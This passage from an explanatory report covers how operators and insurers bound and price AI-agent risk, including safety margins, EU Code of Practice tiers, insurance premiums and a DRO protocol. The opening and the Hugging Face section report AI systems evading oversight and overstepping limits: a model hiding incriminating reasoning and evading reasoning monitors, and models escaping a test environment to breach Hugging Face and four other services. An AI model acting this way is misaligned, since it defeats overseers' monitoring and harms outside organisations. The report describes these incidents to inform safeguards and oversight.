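OpenAI's judgment rests partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges has become harder. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. The overview also reports that Astra misbehaves less often. In the firm's terms, the baseline rate may have fallen while the monitor's safeguard factor rose, so an operator that kept using the old factor would overestimate its protection.

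### What OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI responded with several pauses, according to its own posts and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

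| What OpenAI paused | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most capable models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | Varied | A more limited and secure route for running code, and an assessment of each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
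| Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on September 1 | None stated |

Reuters reports in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* that the company did not answer questions about when the two weeks began. According to Help Net Security, the stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and the expanded monitoring increases the computing needed to run the models it covers by an estimated 20%.

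The breach mattered more for disproving the assumption that the test environment would contain the models than for adding one to the incident count. Going from no incidents to one in a unit of exposure raises the upper limit on the rate from 3.0 to 4.74, or by 58%, which cannot explain a response this large. OpenAI also had early evidence about Astra by the time it announced the pauses, so the breach was not the only reason for them.

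The number of incidents is debatable. Five organisations suffered a breach, but the attacks came from the same failure of containment, so treating them as one incident with five victims fits the facts better, as long as the loss figure covers all five. Counting five independent incidents would raise the upper limit from 4.74 to 10.5.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. These incidents were near misses, and a rule set in advance, such as pausing after the second escape, could have led OpenAI to act weeks earlier.

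The conditions for resuming were all engineering requirements, and none required a set amount of operation without incidents. That is sensible when incidents are rare, but it makes the case for resuming depend on how well the new controls work. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. But a safeguard that stops one incident in one replay could still miss up to 95% of similar incidents (the exact one-sided 95% confidence limit), so the test needs many variations. Reuters reports that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how well monitoring a model's reasoning works.

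While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Like the firm's trial on part of its work, these smaller runs continued to provide evidence during the pause.

### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they meet the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they commit to defining in advance how much risk they will accept. For each serious risk, a developer normally sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must explain how the tiers determine whether the risk is acceptable and why that test is sound. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. Otherwise,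 it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then reassess the risks.

In established risk management, organisations also set their criteria before they analyse the risk, according to Ziosi and colleagues. An organisation that sets them afterwards can choose criteria that its product already meets.

The Code does not give a size for the margin. It has to suit the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

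- The risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Tests may not bring out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, or someone may get round them.

For the firm, these correspond to a baseline rate that drifts, the limits on its estimate of that rate, and the range for each safeguard factor. If a developer measures risk as expected loss, the acceptance test is

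best estimate + margin ≤ highest acceptable loss

DRO replaces the left-hand side with the worst-case expected loss, so for a Wasserstein ball

margin = radius × slope

The slope is the cost of one extra baseline incident under a given safeguard. A radius of 3.74 incidents a year therefore gives a margin of $7.5 million if the firm does nothing, $3.7 million with the monitor, $1.5 million with human approval and zero under suspension. A flat margin of $2 million for every option would cover one extra incident a year with no safeguard, two with the monitor and five with human approval, so it would make the weaker options look safer than they are.

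Margins also compound. With human approval, the firm's worst-case number of incidents is about 9.5 times its best estimate. Adding separate margins for the baseline rate (374%) and the safeguard factor (100%) would give only 5.7 times the best estimate.

Past forecasting errors are a good basis for setting a safety margin. Forecasts from OpenAI's simulated deployments were usually within a factor of 5 of the actual rate of misbehaviour, though one was too low by a factor of 21. A developer with that record and a limit of one failure in 100,000 conversations should require a forecast no higher than one in 500,000 to cover the usual errors, or below one in 2.1 million to cover the worst one.

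### How insurers price agents with little loss data

Insurers must decide whether to accept a risk and what to charge for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) finds that most insurers have not priced the risk from AI agents. Most of their exposure is "silent coverage", meaning that existing cyber and liability policies may cover losses from agents even though the premiums don't account for them. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

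Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, claims from a year ago describe agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. They propose using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" and varying premiums with the design of the system and its safeguards. The corresponding author works for an AI underwriting company, which would benefit from a larger market. Test scores also have the same problem here as in the firm's ambiguity set, because an insurer has to know how far they can be from real loss rates.

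Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a more detailed method. They price each episode of work from the customer's exposed assets, the kind of task and the log of what the agent did. Fixed rules score each action, mainly by how irreversible it is, and convert the scores into an expected claim. The premium is

(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

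where θ and λ are loadings that the insurer chooses, and the average in the second term is the CVaR.

Such a premium can influence the choice of safeguard. Suppose, for example, that the insurer covers every loss, sets θ at 0.2 and uses the firm's best estimates.

| Option | Safeguard plus premium, λ = 0.1 ($ million) | Safeguard plus premium, λ = 0.2 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A: nothing more | 3.09 | 3.79 |
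| B: automated monitor | 2.17 | 2.63 |
| C: human approval | 2.25 | 2.53 |
| D: suspend the feature | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Human approval becomes cheaper than the monitor when λ is above about 0.15. Neither loading accounts for ambiguity by itself, because both use a single distribution. If the firm added no safeguard, an insurer that assumed the upper limit of 4.74 incidents a year would charge it at least $11.4 million for cover, which is more than the firm's worst-case losses.

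In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per episode. Xu and colleagues' method reduced the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. Because the losses were simulated, these figures are weak evidence of the method's accuracy on real claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 economic labels without changes, which supports the rules but does not show that the rules predict losses.

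The results on real logs are more modest. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it would rank a risky run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 0.676, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer. On 1,000 real logs, using the score to decide when to intervene cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, though the dollar losses still came from the rules.

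Their rule uses ordinary expected loss and calls for intervening when the expected reduction in claims is greater than the cost of the intervention. If a review costs $20 and prevents 80% of $2 million losses, it pays for itself on any action with more than a 1 in 80,000 chance of causing such a loss. An operator with sparse data will have difficulty telling a 1 in 80,000 chance from a 1 in 800,000 one.

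Xu and colleagues also prove that the number of past episodes an insurer needs to price an agent's risk grows with the number of features that describe the agent's work. The number of episodes stays small for an agent with a defined role and fixed permissions, but not for a general-purpose agent, so they conclude that only defined roles are insurable.

One faulty model could cause losses for many of an insurer's customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose each policy costs an insurer $1 million on average in a normal year and $10 million in a year with a shared failure, which has a 5% chance of happening. The expected cost is then $1.45 million per policy. If losses were independent, selling more policies would make the average cost per policy more predictable from year to year. With shared failures,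 its standard deviation never falls below about $1.96 million, however many policies the insurer sells. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a model provider. An operator with such a policy would still bear the losses most likely to hit many operators at once.

### A protocol from operations research

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-step protocol for designing autonomous systems. It is the closest thing to a written procedure for applying DRO to AI agents, and most of the firm's calculations fit into it.

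| Step | In the firm's case |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the limits that the system must never break, and the loss to minimise | No deletion without a backup; annual cost at $2 million per incident |
| 2. List the plausible ways in which conditions could shift | A new model, new clients, less attentive reviewers |
| 3. Choose the type of ambiguity set | A range for the baseline rate and for each safeguard factor |
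| 4. Set its size from past periods of stress | Exact limits from one incident and from planted cases |
| 5. Choose a balance between caution and performance | Human approval costs $1.9 million at the best estimate and $5.3 million in the worst case; suspension costs $4.0 million in both |
| 6. Tie actions during operation to breaches of the worst-case limits | Suspend the feature if incidents get past reviewers faster than the range allows |

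The fourth step is the hardest to follow when incident data are sparse. A power company can use records of its worst storms, but an operator with one incident has no such history, so the firm uses exact limits and tests instead.

For the sixth step, Dai and colleagues describe a response that becomes stricter as evidence of risk grows. One breach of a hard limit narrows what the system may do. Repeated breaches switch it to a more conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise each action. The operator sets these triggers by weighing missed dangers against false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload, and logs each response and its reason. The proposal is conceptual, so there are no results yet on whether operators who follow it choose better safeguards. Reporting the best-estimate and worst-case results together, which they also recommend, takes almost no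 effort to adopt.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A board member, regulator, insurer or client reviewing a safeguard cannot judge it from its name or one test score, so they should ask for five things.

| Item | What to ask for | The firm's answer for human approval |
|---|---|---|
| The ambiguity set | Every range that the operator treats as plausible, and what it left out | 0.05 to 4.74 baseline incidents a year, with 10% to 40% getting through; incidents that cluster or cost more than $2 million left out |
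| Its justification | The data, confidence level and system version behind each limit | One incident in one year without added safeguards, with a 95% upper limit |
| The worst case | The distribution that makes each option most expensive, with its cost beside the best estimate | 4.74 baseline incidents a year, with 40% getting through: $5.3 million, compared with $1.9 million |
| The safeguard factor | Tests on the operator's own system, the number of cases and any allowance for work that escapes | Reviewers missed 10 of 50 planted actions; the range allows for 10% of work escaping review |
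| The trigger for revision | The event, the action that follows and the person responsible | Two incidents past reviewers within ten and a half months suspend the feature; a new model means a new test |

The reviewer should then ask which single assumption, if wrong, would change the choice. For the firm, one such assumption is the 10% allowance for work that escapes review.

Developers' public documents cover some of these questions much better than others. OpenAI's posts on Astra define the Critical threshold and describe in detail the tests behind the decision, but they don't give a range for the probability of a serious incident or the expected loss with and without each safeguard. So a reviewer can check whether OpenAI followed its policy, but not whether a cheaper or stronger set of safeguards would have been a better choice.

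Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers should publish both the warning level that would trigger action and the reasoning that leads from the warning to the action. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file "if-then" plans before a crisis, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. He expects resistance because a written trigger limits managers' discretion and false alarms are expensive. A reviewer with less power than a regulator can still ask for a dated copy of the plan and compare it with what the operator does after its next near miss.
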